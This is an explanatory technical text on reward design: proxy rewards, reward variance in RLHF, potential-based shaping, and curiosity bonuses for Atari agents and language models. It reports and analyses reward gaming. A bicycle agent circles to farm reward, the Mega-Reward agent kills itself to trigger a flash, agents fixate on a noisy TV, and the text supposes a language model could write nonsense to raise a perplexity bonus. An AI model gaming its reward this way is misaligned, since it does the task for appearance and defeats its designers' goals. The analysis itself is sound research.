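For the two arms, the action-influence is $(0.005/0.5)^2 = 0.0001$. Russo proves that one round raises the success rate by exactly this fraction of its current value, which here is $0.0001 \times 0.5 = 0.00005$. Action-influence can't be negative, so exact imitation of true successes never makes a policy worse, and when the method fails, it's because it barely changes the policy.

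Now suppose the designer sorts the attempts by a different criterion, a proxy for success. Marking the proxy's quantities with a tilde, Russo's Proposition 7.1 says that

$$\frac{A(s,\tilde\pi_+)}{A(s,\pi_+)} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde{\mathcal{I}}(s)}{\mathcal{I}(s)}}\;\cdot\;\operatorname{Corr}_{a \sim \pi_0}\big(A(s,a),\,\tilde A(s,a)\big).$$

The left side is the gain in true success from imitating proxy successes, divided by the gain from imitating true ones. The square root compares how sharply the two criteria separate the actions. The advantage $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is how much better than average an action is by the true criterion, and $\tilde A(s,a)$ is the same quantity for the proxy. Their correlation, which lies between −1 and 1, measures how well the proxy agrees with the goal. Imitating proxy successes therefore produces the larger gain whenever the proxy separates the actions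 sharply enough to make up for its imperfect agreement with the goal.

Suppose a proxy marks 40 per cent of attempts with the worse arm as successes and 60 per cent of those with the better arm. These rates are far off, since the arms' true success rates differ by only one percentage point. The proxy's action-influence is $(0.1/0.5)^2 = 0.04$, which is 400 times the true value, and the correlation is 1 because the proxy ranks the arms correctly. The gain should therefore be $\sqrt{400} = 20$ times as large, or 0.001. A direct calculation gives the same gain. The agent now picks the better arm with probability 0.6, so its expected success rate is $0.6 \times 0.505 + 0.4 \times 0.495 = 0.501$.

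If the proxy ranks the arms in reverse, the correlation is −1 and the agent loses 0.001 instead. The policy changes by the same amount in both cases. Russo points out that when the reward is true success, a designer can tell from the size of that change how much the policy has improved, without testing it again. With a proxy, the size of the change shows only how much the policy has improved as measured by the proxy. For example, a reward for agreeing with the majority of a language model's own answers can distinguish sharply between the answers even when the majority is wrong.

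With repeated rounds, the agent learns the same policy from the true criterion as from a proxy that ranks the arms correctly. To choose the better arm 99 per cent of the time, it needs 230 rounds with true successes and 12 with the proxy. This is what we would expect if the advantage of an indirect reward comes from the process of learning rather than from the final policy.

The proposition assumes that the agent knows the probabilities exactly, so it leaves out the attempts needed to estimate them. For example, a proxy with success rates of 0.005 and 0.015 would multiply the gain by 50, because action-influence depends on the spread relative to the average. But only one attempt in a hundred would count as a success, so the agent would need far more attempts to collect the same number of successful examples.

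Designers face this problem when they train an agent to imitate only the best attempts. Many tasks give a score instead of a success or failure, and designers often count every attempt that scores above some threshold as a success. Russo illustrates the effect with 100 arms that each give a reward between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine of them average 0.5, with most rewards close to 0 or 1. The other arm reliably gives about 0.9. The agent starts by choosing each arm with equal probability, and Russo compares thresholds with a faithful baseline that counts an attempt as a success with probability equal to its reward.

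With the faithful baseline, the good arm succeeds 1.8 times as often as the others. With a threshold of 0.8, it passes about 92 per cent of the time and the volatile arms about 30 per cent, a ratio of roughly three, so the policy improves faster. But the good arm rarely yields a value close to 1. At a threshold of around 0.97 it passes no more often than the others, and at 0.99 it passes only 1.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for the volatile arms. Imitation then moves the agent away from the best arm, because a threshold this high rewards luck.

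### Accuracy and reward variance

Language models usually train by policy gradients instead of pure imitation, but Russo shows that the first small step towards imitating true successes points in the same direction as a policy-gradient step. So the sharpness of the reward should matter for policy gradients too.

For many tasks, nobody can write the goal as a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the agent learned from those preferences. Their agents learned Atari games and simulated robot movements without access to the reward function, with human feedback on less than 1 per cent of their behaviour. About an hour of human time was enough to train some complex new behaviours. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which grew out of this work, trains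 a network called a reward model on human judgements and then trains a language model to score highly on it.

Developers mostly judge reward models by accuracy, the proportion of pairs of answers that the model ranks in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that accuracy leaves out something essential, because it ignores the size of the differences between rewards. They propose also looking at reward variance. For a prompt $x$, a language model $\pi$ and a reward $r$, it is

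$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

or half the average squared difference between the rewards of two answers drawn independently from the language model. Suppose the model writes two answers equally often. A reward model that gives them 0.51 and 0.50 has a reward variance of 0.000025, and one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a variance of 0.16. If the first answer really is better, both reward models are perfectly accurate. Answers that the language model almost never writes contribute almost nothing to the variance, however extreme their rewards.

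Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3},$$

where the average is over the training prompts at the start of training. If the variance falls to a thousandth of its value, the minimum time rises tenfold. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the one used in training. Earlier work had shown that low reward variance makes the gradient small for models that choose their words by the usual softmax formula. A small gradient could still have grown quickly once training began, but Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small too, so training stays slow for a while. The result gives only a minimum time, and a high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

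A second theorem shows that accuracy alone does not guarantee fast learning. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which improvement takes arbitrarily long. The one in the proof ranks every answer correctly but keeps all the rewards within a tiny range. There is also an almost completely inaccurate model with which the true reward rises in a time of order $1/\pi(y)$, where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the starting policy gives to a particular good answer $y$. This model gives $y$ a reward of 1 and all other answers rewards near zero, in an order that can be almost entirely wrong.

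With 1,000 possible answers, the "almost completely inaccurate" second reward model might rank only 0.2 per cent of pairs correctly, but those are the pairs that include the good answer. Its mistakes are among answers that the policy will soon stop giving. Accuracy counts these mistakes the same as ones that would push the policy towards bad answers. The proof assumes that each answer has its own parameter, so that learning about one answer has no direct effect on another, which isn't true of real language models.

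Some methods don't depend on separation. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this, because the choice depends only on how the answers are ranked.

### When a proxy beat the true reward

Razin and colleagues tested the theory with language models of about 1 to 3 billion parameters and reward models of up to 8 billion. Judging thousands of answers by hand would have been too expensive, so they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the "ground truth". This let them train a language model directly on the measure they later used to judge it, which is impossible when the goal is to satisfy real people.

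For their main experiment, they trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences. The reward models differed in how many of the training comparisons came from the language model's own answers. They also built a flattened version of the ground truth by multiplying its rewards by 0.001 on half the prompts, which left all the rankings unchanged. These are the values for the two extremes among the trained reward models and for both versions of the ground truth, with accuracy measured on the language model's own answers:

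| Training reward | Reward variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained only on the language model's own answers | 0.630 | 0.660 |
| Reward model trained only on other answers | 0.314 | 0.587 |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 1.000 |
| Flattened ground truth | 0.111 | 1.000 |

Razin and colleagues scaled each reward to have the same overall spread across all prompts and answers. A variance of 0.256 therefore means that only about a quarter of the variation in the ground-truth reward was between answers to the same prompt. The rest was between prompts, and a language model can't improve by choosing easier prompts. The reward models had a larger share of their variation between answers to the same prompt, which the language model could use to improve.

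The language model trained on the flattened ground truth improved much more slowly than those trained on less accurate rewards. For the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the ground-truth reward more than training on the ground truth itself. The lead was larger in another version of the experiment, which used a 1-billion-parameter model prepared on different data.

The proxy was ahead for only about one of the three passes through the training data, which the software counted as six epochs of half the prompts each. After that, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner with the proxies than with the accurate rewards. It can even fall if training on a proxy continues for long enough, a problem known as over-optimization. The accurate rewards also changed the language model less for a given improvement in the ground-truth reward, which makes the model less likely to lose abilities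 it had before.

After one epoch of the main experiment, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the increase in the ground-truth reward, and the average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. In the two versions with a 1-billion-parameter model and the same ground truth, the correlations for variance alone were 0.41 and 0.26. Each figure comes from only a few reward models, including one designed to be accurate but have low variance, so the exact values don't mean much, but they suggest that variance works better as an addition to accuracy than as a replacement.

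Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, but it also multiplies the noise in the gradient, which training estimates from a small sample of the language model's answers. In preliminary tests, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling didn't change the pattern. Learning speed seems to depend on how large the useful differences are compared with everything else that varies.

Since reward variance depends on which answers the language model tends to write, the best reward should differ between models, much as the solution to the optimal reward problem differs between agents. Razin and colleagues tested this with four publicly available reward models. The table shows how much the ground-truth reward rose after two epochs of training:

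| Language model | Tulu (8B) | GRM-Llama (3B) | GRM-Gemma (2B) | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.320 | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.097 | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.101 |

The 8-billion-parameter Tulu reward model was clearly the best choice for Llama-3.2-1B, but it did no better than the worst of the others for the instruction-trained version of that model. Choosing a reward model for its variance alone is risky. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with all three language models and produced the largest increases in its own score, but it was also the least accurate on their answers and never produced the largest increase in the ground truth. For the 3-billion-parameter instruction-trained Llama, the differences between the four reward models were within the variation between runs.

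### Mediocre answers as traps

A reward can also speed up learning by being wrong about particular answers. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that policy-gradient training can get stuck on answers that are better than average but far from the best. In the simplest version of their analysis, where each answer has its own separate score inside the model, the score of answer $y$ changes at the rate

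$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. An answer gains ground if its reward is above average, but how fast it gains also depends on how often the model already gives it.

Suppose a model gives a bad answer worth 0 with probability 0.89, a mediocre answer worth 0.5 with probability 0.10 and the best answer, worth 1, with probability 0.01. The average reward is 0.06. The mediocre answer's score grows at a rate of $0.10 \times 0.44 = 0.044$, and the best answer's at $0.01 \times 0.94 = 0.0094$. As the model gives the mediocre answer more often, the average reward approaches 0.5. The best answer's lead over the average then falls from 0.94 toward 0.5, and the model still rarely gives it.

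If the reward instead wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the average reward falls to 0.01, and only the best answer's score grows. Progress is slower at first because the policy misses the early gain from moving to the mediocre answer. But by the time this policy gives the best answer more than half the time, the policy trained on the true reward still gives it only about 1 per cent of the time.

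In this example, the incorrect reward has a lower variance at the start than the true one (0.010 compared with 0.031), so an inaccurate reward can help even without increasing the initial variance. The error helps here by keeping the model from settling on the mediocre answer. This benefit depends on the model being more likely to give the mediocre answer than the best one. If the best answer were already common, the error would only discard useful information.

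Shang and colleagues classify other errors by the same reasoning. An incorrect reward that is still below the average at the start of training usually does little harm, because the policy moves away from that answer anyway. The exception is an incorrect reward for one of the best answers. Errors on very unlikely answers also have little effect. But a bad answer with too high a reward can slow training even if the reward isn't high enough for the policy to settle on that answer permanently. Giving partial credit for partly correct answers can also backfire if the model is much more likely to produce those than fully correct ones.

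Shang and colleagues used these distinctions to design versions of accuracy that give more weight to harmful mistakes. The new measures were usually better than ordinary accuracy at predicting how a language model would perform after training, but the correlation could still be weak. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell how well a reward will work without training on it.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

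A designer may want faster learning without any risk of changing which policy is best. The standard example of that risk is in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which describes training an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, because on each lap it collected the reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

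Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the extra rewards that avoid this problem. These rewards, used in potential-based shaping, equal $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for a move from $s$ to $s'$, where the potential $\Phi$ is the designer's score for how promising a state looks. Klassen's (2016) lecture on the paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a small version of the bicycle problem. Four positions lie in a row, with the goal beyond the last one. Each move between positions gives a reward of $-1$, reaching the goal gives 100, and rewards are not discounted ($\gamma = 1$).

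Suppose the designer adds 3 to the reward for every move towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can do this forever. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions, a step forward still earns 2, but a step back loses 4. Going forward and back therefore loses 2, as it did before the designer added anything.

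The same cancellation happens in every environment, so the discounted extra rewards from state $s$ onwards always add up to $-\Phi(s)$. If $Q(s,a)$ now stands for the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, the extra reward changes it to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi(s)$ doesn't depend on the action, the best action in each state stays the best. Klassen notes that the same amount is subtracted from the returns of any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also remains nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant, can make a suboptimal policy optimal in some environment.

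Shaping can still speed up learning because it gives the agent information earlier. If $\Phi(s)$ were exactly the highest return achievable from $s$, the shaped reward for each action would immediately show how much long-run return the agent loses by taking it. The best action would lose nothing on average, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would behave perfectly. Designers don't know this potential, but they can approximate it, for example by the distance to the goal or the number of subgoals completed. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, shaping produces the same updates as starting the agent with estimates of $Q$ based on the potential. A good approximation therefore gives the agent a better first guess, which it can correct with experience.

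The drawback of this safety is that shaping can't spread the rewards of different answers further apart, which helped the proxies in the language-model experiments. If the potential is zero once an answer is complete and there is no discounting, the extra rewards over a whole answer add up to minus the potential of the prompt. Every answer to that prompt receives the same extra amount, so shaping changes neither the ranking of the answers nor the reward variance.

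## Curiosity and novelty bonuses

A curiosity bonus gives the agent extra reward for reaching anything unfamiliar. The designer hopes that an agent that keeps finding new situations will eventually reach the goal. Unlike potential-based shaping, this doesn't require the designer to know roughly which states are promising. It also doesn't require a similar judgement from another source, such as the language model with prior knowledge of NetHack that Motif used.

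Such a bonus should help most when the direct reward is sparse. Suppose an agent must choose correctly between two doors 20 times in a row. A wrong choice sends it back to the start, and only the last room contains a reward. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts ($2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$). Every failure earns zero, whether at the first choice or the twentieth, so the agent learns nothing from failing.

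Now suppose the agent also earns a bonus for entering a room it has rarely seen. It learns to return to the furthest room it has reached, where a random choice has an even chance of opening the door to the next. An agent that could always find its way back would need about 40 attempts on average, two for each door.

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is the standard test of curiosity and novelty bonuses. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) reports that an agent acting at random in the game earns a reward about once every half a million steps.

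### Counting visits

The simplest way to measure unfamiliarity is to count. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, start from an algorithm that values a state $x$ as

$$V(x) = \max_a \left[\hat R(x,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[V(x')] + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right].$$

Here $\hat R(x,a)$ is the average reward the agent has received for action $a$ in state $x$, $x'$ is the next state, and $N(x,a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried $a$ in $x$. With $\beta = 1$, the bonus is 1 after one try, 0.5 after four and 0.1 after a hundred. The bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of tries because the error in an average shrinks at that rate. It is therefore large where the agent's estimates could be badly wrong and fades as they improve, unlike the bicycle's reward for riding towards the goal, which never faded.

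Counting fails when the state is a picture, because almost no screen of a video game ever appears twice. Bellemare and colleagues therefore replace the count with a "pseudo-count". They train a density model, which assigns a probability to each screen based on the screens seen so far. Let $\rho$ be the probability of screen $x$ before the agent sees it again and $\rho'$ its probability just afterwards. If these probabilities came from real counts, with $\hat N$ sightings of $x$ among $\hat n$ screens, they would satisfy

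$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}.$$

If a screen has made up 2 of the last 100 screens, one more sighting raises its probability from 0.02 to 3/101, or about 0.0297, and the formula returns 2. If the model's estimate moves only from 0.02 to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196, because a screen counts as familiar when seeing it barely changes the model. The model also gives some probability to screens that resemble earlier ones, so a screen the agent has never seen can still count as partly familiar.

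In the Atari experiments, the bonus was $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}$. The agent receives 0.5 for an entirely new screen and about 0.05 for one with a pseudo-count of 1, so it gets most of the bonus the first time it sees a screen.

### Rewarding errors of prediction

Another method trains a network to predict what the agent will see next and rewards the agent for the network's errors, which tend to be largest in situations unlike those in its training. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) tested an early version on 14 Atari games. In Seaquest, the network was bad at predicting what would happen when the agent's submarine resurfaced, so the agent earned a high bonus for resurfacing and eventually learned to do it at the right time. But when an environment changed dramatically, the network predicted almost every state badly. The agent then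 earned nearly the same bonus everywhere, so the bonus no longer guided its exploration.

Predicting every pixel also wastes the bonus on details that have nothing to do with the agent, such as leaves moving in the wind. Pathak and colleagues introduced the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) in 2017 to leave out such details. At each step, ICM does the following.

1. An encoder $\phi$ turns the screens before and after the action into two short lists of numbers, $\phi(s_t)$ and $\phi(s_{t+1})$.
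2. An "inverse model" works out from these two lists which action $a_t$ the agent took. Its mistakes train the encoder, which therefore keeps what the agent can affect and has no incentive to keep the rest.
3. A "forward model" predicts the second list from the first list and the action. Call its prediction $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$.
4. The agent receives the bonus $r^{\text{int}}_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$, where $\eta$ sets its size.

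Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoid predicting the future at all. Their method, RND, uses two networks. The target network $f$ has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen $x$ into a list of numbers. The predictor $\hat f$ trains on the screens the agent has seen and learns to reproduce those numbers. The bonus is the predictor's error,

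$$r^{\text{int}} = \lVert \hat f(x;\theta) - f(x)\rVert^2.$$

The predictor reproduces these numbers well only for screens similar to those it has trained on, so the numbers are useful even though they have no meaning in themselves.

A predictor that learned to copy the target network perfectly would give every screen, even a new one, a bonus of zero. To test whether this happens, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with a varying number of images of another digit. Its error on unseen images of that digit fell as the training set included more examples of it, so the error did measure unfamiliarity.

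RND also treats the end of a game differently for the two kinds of reward. If the future bonus stopped at "game over", the agent would avoid a risky jump into an unexplored room, even though it could continue exploring in the next game. So the bonus carries over from one game to the next. The game score can't safely carry over, because the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. RND therefore estimates the future score and the future bonus separately and adds the two estimates.

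### Montezuma's Revenge and the other Atari games

Most earlier agents scored close to zero on Montezuma's Revenge. With the pseudo-count bonus, the agent consistently got through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million. Two years later, the best RND agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level. Burda and colleagues believed it was the first agent to beat the average human score without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Most of their experiments used about 2 billion frames, so the extra rooms don't by themselves show that RND is the better bonus.

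These results also combine the effect of the bonus with that of the learning algorithm. Bellemare and colleagues, for instance, changed how their agents estimated future reward, which improved scores with and without the bonus. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, made the comparison fairer by giving every agent the same strong learning algorithm, Rainbow, and changing only the bonus. The recent bonuses produced no significant improvement on Montezuma's Revenge or the other games with sparse rewards. On easier games, they sometimes did worse than $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes a random action. In the 2020 version of the study, the bonuses did raise scores on Montezuma's Revenge, but they again produced no meaningful gain over $\epsilon$-greedy exploration more generally.

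The famous results probably reflect Montezuma's Revenge more than games in general. In that game, keys open doors and doors lead to new rooms, so novelty correlates unusually well with progress. In a game where random play already earns points, the agent needs the bonus less, and chasing it takes time away from scoring.

### Playing without the score

In games where novelty correlates well with the score, an agent might play well without receiving the score at all. RND agents trained only on the novelty bonus consistently found more than half the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, and one run found 21. In four of five runs with the best settings, the best game reached 6,700 points. The agents didn't play that well consistently, because picking up the same key stopped earning a bonus once it was familiar.

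Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, compare agents trained without the game score to agents trained with it. All the learning agents used PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, and played each Atari game for 100 million frames. The table shows their average game reward per step over all of training.

| Training reward | Breakout | Seaquest | Montezuma's Revenge |
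|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 0.007 | 0.155 | 0.0003 |
| Game score | 0.058 | 0.764 | 0.0003 |
| ICM bonus only | 0.070 | 0.179 | 0.0000 |
| RND bonus only | 0.079 | 0.142 | 0.2163 |
| Game score and ICM bonus | 0.130 | 1.738 | 1.0620 |
| Game score and RND bonus | 0.074 | 1.099 | 4.2374 |

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, agents trained on either bonus alone scored more points than agents trained on the score. One likely reason is that losing the ball returns the agent to a screen it knows well, while keeping it in play leads to new arrangements of bricks. In Seaquest, a submarine shooting game, agents trained on a bonus alone did little better than random play, or slightly worse. In all three games, agents trained on the score plus a bonus did better than agents trained on the score alone. These results look more favourable to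 bonuses than those of Taïga and colleagues, but Matusch and colleagues trained each kind of agent only once per game, and used PPO instead of Rainbow.

*Mega-Reward* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested a reward for control instead of novelty. The agent earns more as it influences more of the screen, including indirectly, such as by moving a paddle that redirects a ball. Without access to the score, it did much better than a score-trained PPO agent on 8 of 18 Atari games and about equally well on 2 more. It also learned to kill itself in games that end with a flashing screen, because when the flash follows the agent's own action, the reward counts the flash as control over the whole screen.

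Song and colleagues object to this kind of test. If someone reversed the sign of a game's score, an agent trained only on an intrinsic reward would behave the same way and would probably do worse than random play. Its success therefore depends on the game's design. Game designers usually want players to see new places and gain new powers as they improve, but the designer of another task may have no reason to do so.

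Matusch and colleagues also measured how well intrinsic objectives correlate with the score and with similarity to human play. For each of 26 combinations of agent and game, they calculated the variety of screens the agent saw (input entropy), how much it could have learned about the game's rules (information gain) and how much its actions influenced the next screen (empowerment). To measure similarity to human play, they divided the number of distinct screens that both the agent and humans saw by the number that either saw. They first shrank the screens to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness.

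| Objective | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |

Agents that saw a wide variety of screens resembled human players more than agents that scored well did, though empowerment predicted this resemblance no better than the score. The link with screen variety may come partly from how resemblance was measured, because an agent that sees few screens can't overlap much with people who see many. Within Montezuma's Revenge, the three objectives had correlations of only 0.00 to 0.19 with the score. A correlation across existing agents also doesn't show what would happen if a new agent tried to maximize the objective.

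*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared children, adults and trained agents in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. The people had up to 20 minutes to play, with no instructions about what to achieve. On every measure, adults explored better than the agents trained on intrinsic rewards. An agent trained on a reward tailored to the game's achievements also beat those agents on most measures, although its reward closely resembled some of the measures.

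People who achieved more in the game also had higher entropy and empowerment, but not higher information gain. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a player can gain a lot of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most of those actions do nothing. Their findings match the earlier study's on variety but not on information gain, so it is still unclear which intrinsic objective, if any, best describes human exploration.

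### The noisy television

An agent that earns reward for prediction errors may become fixated on anything random. The usual illustration is a television showing static. Nobody can predict the next frame, so the agent can stay in front of the screen and collect the bonus indefinitely. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, express the problem in one equation. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown facts about how the environment works and $h_t$ for everything the agent has seen and done before the new observation $s_t$. If the agent's predictions make the best use of that history, its expected surprise is

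$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(s_t \mid h_t)\big] = I(s_t;\theta \mid h_t) + H(s_t \mid h_t,\theta).$$

The first term on the right is the information the observation gives about the environment. The second is the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew everything about the environment. Both terms add equally to the reward.

Suppose an agent is rewarded for surprise and can watch either repeated tosses of a fair coin or a lamp whose fixed colour is equally likely to be red or green. The first look at the lamp gives one bit of surprise and reveals its colour, so later looks give none. Every coin toss gives one bit, so after 100 tosses the agent has received 100 bits of reward without learning anything about the coin.

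ICM removes some noise by ignoring whatever the agent's actions don't affect. But if the agent has a remote control that switches a TV to a random channel, its own action produces the noise, so ICM doesn't ignore it. RND's target depends only on the current screen, so random events can't make it unpredictable in principle, but static still makes every screen new. When Song and colleagues added moderate noise to the screens of Montezuma's Revenge, an RND agent scored 313. When they also hid the parts of the screen that the agent didn't control, directly or indirectly, it scored 7,934.

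Another remedy is to reward learning progress, meaning how much an observation improves the prediction of that same observation:

$$r_t = \log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(s_t)}{p_{\text{before}}(s_t)}.$$

Here $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ are the probabilities that the model assigns to $s_t$, given the previous state and action, before and after it learns from $s_t$. Once the model has learned that the coin is fair, another toss doesn't improve its predictions, so the reward is zero. The drawback is the extra computation, because the model has to update after each observation before the agent can receive its reward. Elmoznino and colleagues looked for a version that needs less computation, using a sequence model that adapts to its context without changing its parameters. They proved that no reward computed from a finite number of such a model's predictions equals the true information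 gain in every environment. A close approximation is possible when the result of an action doesn't depend on earlier actions, as when a scientist chooses among independent experiments.

### The alarm

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, work out the best possible policy for each intrinsic reward and ask how well that policy explores. This rules out the possibility that an agent gets stuck watching the noisy television only because it learns badly.

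In their main example, a machine has an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. On its first move, the agent must choose permanently between two modes. In "Inspect", the agent learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the machine's display switches off. In "Play", the display stays on, but the agent isn't told whether the alarm will ring. When the agent presses a button, the display shows a digit that depends on the button and a colour chosen by a fair coin toss. The agent knows this rule from the start. It can hear the alarm in both modes.

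Inspecting is clearly the better way to explore. An agent that inspects misses no information, because it could toss its own coin and write down exactly the kind of record the display would have produced. An agent that plays can't make up for skipping the inspection, because the alarm might still ring later, however long it has been silent.

Viteri and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general definition. Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if some procedure can turn A's record into one that looks like B's, to any required accuracy, whichever possible world the agent is in. The procedure may be random.

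By this definition, several popular rewards favour the wrong choice. Under a surprise-based reward, the first observation yields two bits in either mode. After that, an agent in play mode gains another bit from the colour every second step, while an inspecting agent gains nothing from the blank display. An agent that maximizes surprise therefore always skips the inspection, for any discount below 1. With a pseudo-count bonus based on the one that Bellemare and colleagues used, every best policy also skips it if the agent plans for 64 steps or more. Empowerment favours play too, because the agent can control the digit on the display. In each case, the agent is rewarded for variety or control from which it learns nothing new about the world.

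A reward for information gain leads an agent to inspect if later information counts for less. If timing doesn't matter, inspecting and waiting earn the same expected reward. Learning exactly when or whether the alarm rings provides two bits in expectation, and an agent that just waits eventually gains them too.

Measuring learning in another way can also go wrong. In a second example, the agent can learn four unknown bits at once, or learn three one at a time and never the fourth. Two rewards based on how far the agent's beliefs move are higher for the second option, because several small changes add up to more than one large one, while information gain is higher for the first. Viteri and colleagues prove that when the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each some probability, total information gain always rises when exploration improves.

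The analysis covers ideal policies, and real agents trained on these rewards may learn something useful along the way, as agents in Montezuma's Revenge did. But the result means that better learning wouldn't fix these rewards. In the alarm example, a more capable agent would choose the display more reliably.

### What counts as new for a language model

A language model trained with a verifiable reward (a check of whether its answer is correct) is in the same position as the agent with the 20 doors when all its answers to a question are wrong. Several groups have tried adding curiosity bonuses, but they first had to decide what makes a text unfamiliar. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates methods that measure the novelty of individual word choices from those that measure the novelty of a whole answer.

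Curiosity-Driven Exploration, or CDE, works at the level of words. Part of its bonus is the perplexity of the answer,

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big),$$

where $x$ is the question and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the pieces of text in the answer. If the model typically gave each piece a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. If it gave each piece a probability of one in a thousand, the perplexity is 1,000. The other part comes from a network with several outputs that each estimate how well the answer will do. The more they disagree, the larger the bonus, on the reasoning that the estimates should agree about familiar answers.

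Original reasoning and nonsense can both have high perplexity. Yang and colleagues warn that a model could raise its bonus by writing incoherent text, much as a curious agent can by watching a noisy television. They cite no experiment in which a model did this, but it follows from the formula, and nonsense is easier to produce than an original proof.

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) object to calling this curiosity. In the older work, the bonus depended on how badly the agent predicted its environment, whereas CDE's perplexity bonus depends only on the model's own output. The objection is strongest for models that run experiments or use tools, because they have an environment to learn about. A mathematics problem offers little to discover except which answers are correct, so trying more varied answers may be all the exploration it needs.

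i-MENTOR applies a prediction-error bonus like RND's to whole answers, and only to incorrect ones. The model then has a reason to vary its attempts at questions it can't yet solve. But it can also earn the bonus by failing in new ways.

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, made the opposite choice and gave a bonus only to correct answers. They use a small separate network to turn each answer into a list of numbers $z$ that represents its meaning, then compare it with the stored answers $\Phi(x)$ to the same question:

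$$r^{\text{int}}(y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ is correct}]\,\Big(1 - \max_{z' \in \Phi(x)} \cos(z, z')\Big).$$

The cosine is 1 when two answers have the same representation and lower when they differ. Hu and colleagues train with GRPO, the group-based method from the first section, and add the bonus, multiplied by a weight $\beta$, to each answer's advantage. If three of six answers are right, each right answer has an ordinary advantage of 1. With $\beta = 1$, the bonus might raise this to 1.1 for a near-copy of an earlier answer and to 1.6 for a different solution. If all six are right, the ordinary advantages are zero, but the bonus still rewards the model for using several methods.

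This bonus does nothing when every answer is wrong, so ExTra adds a second technique for hard questions. The model continues from the partial solution that it wrote with the least average uncertainty.

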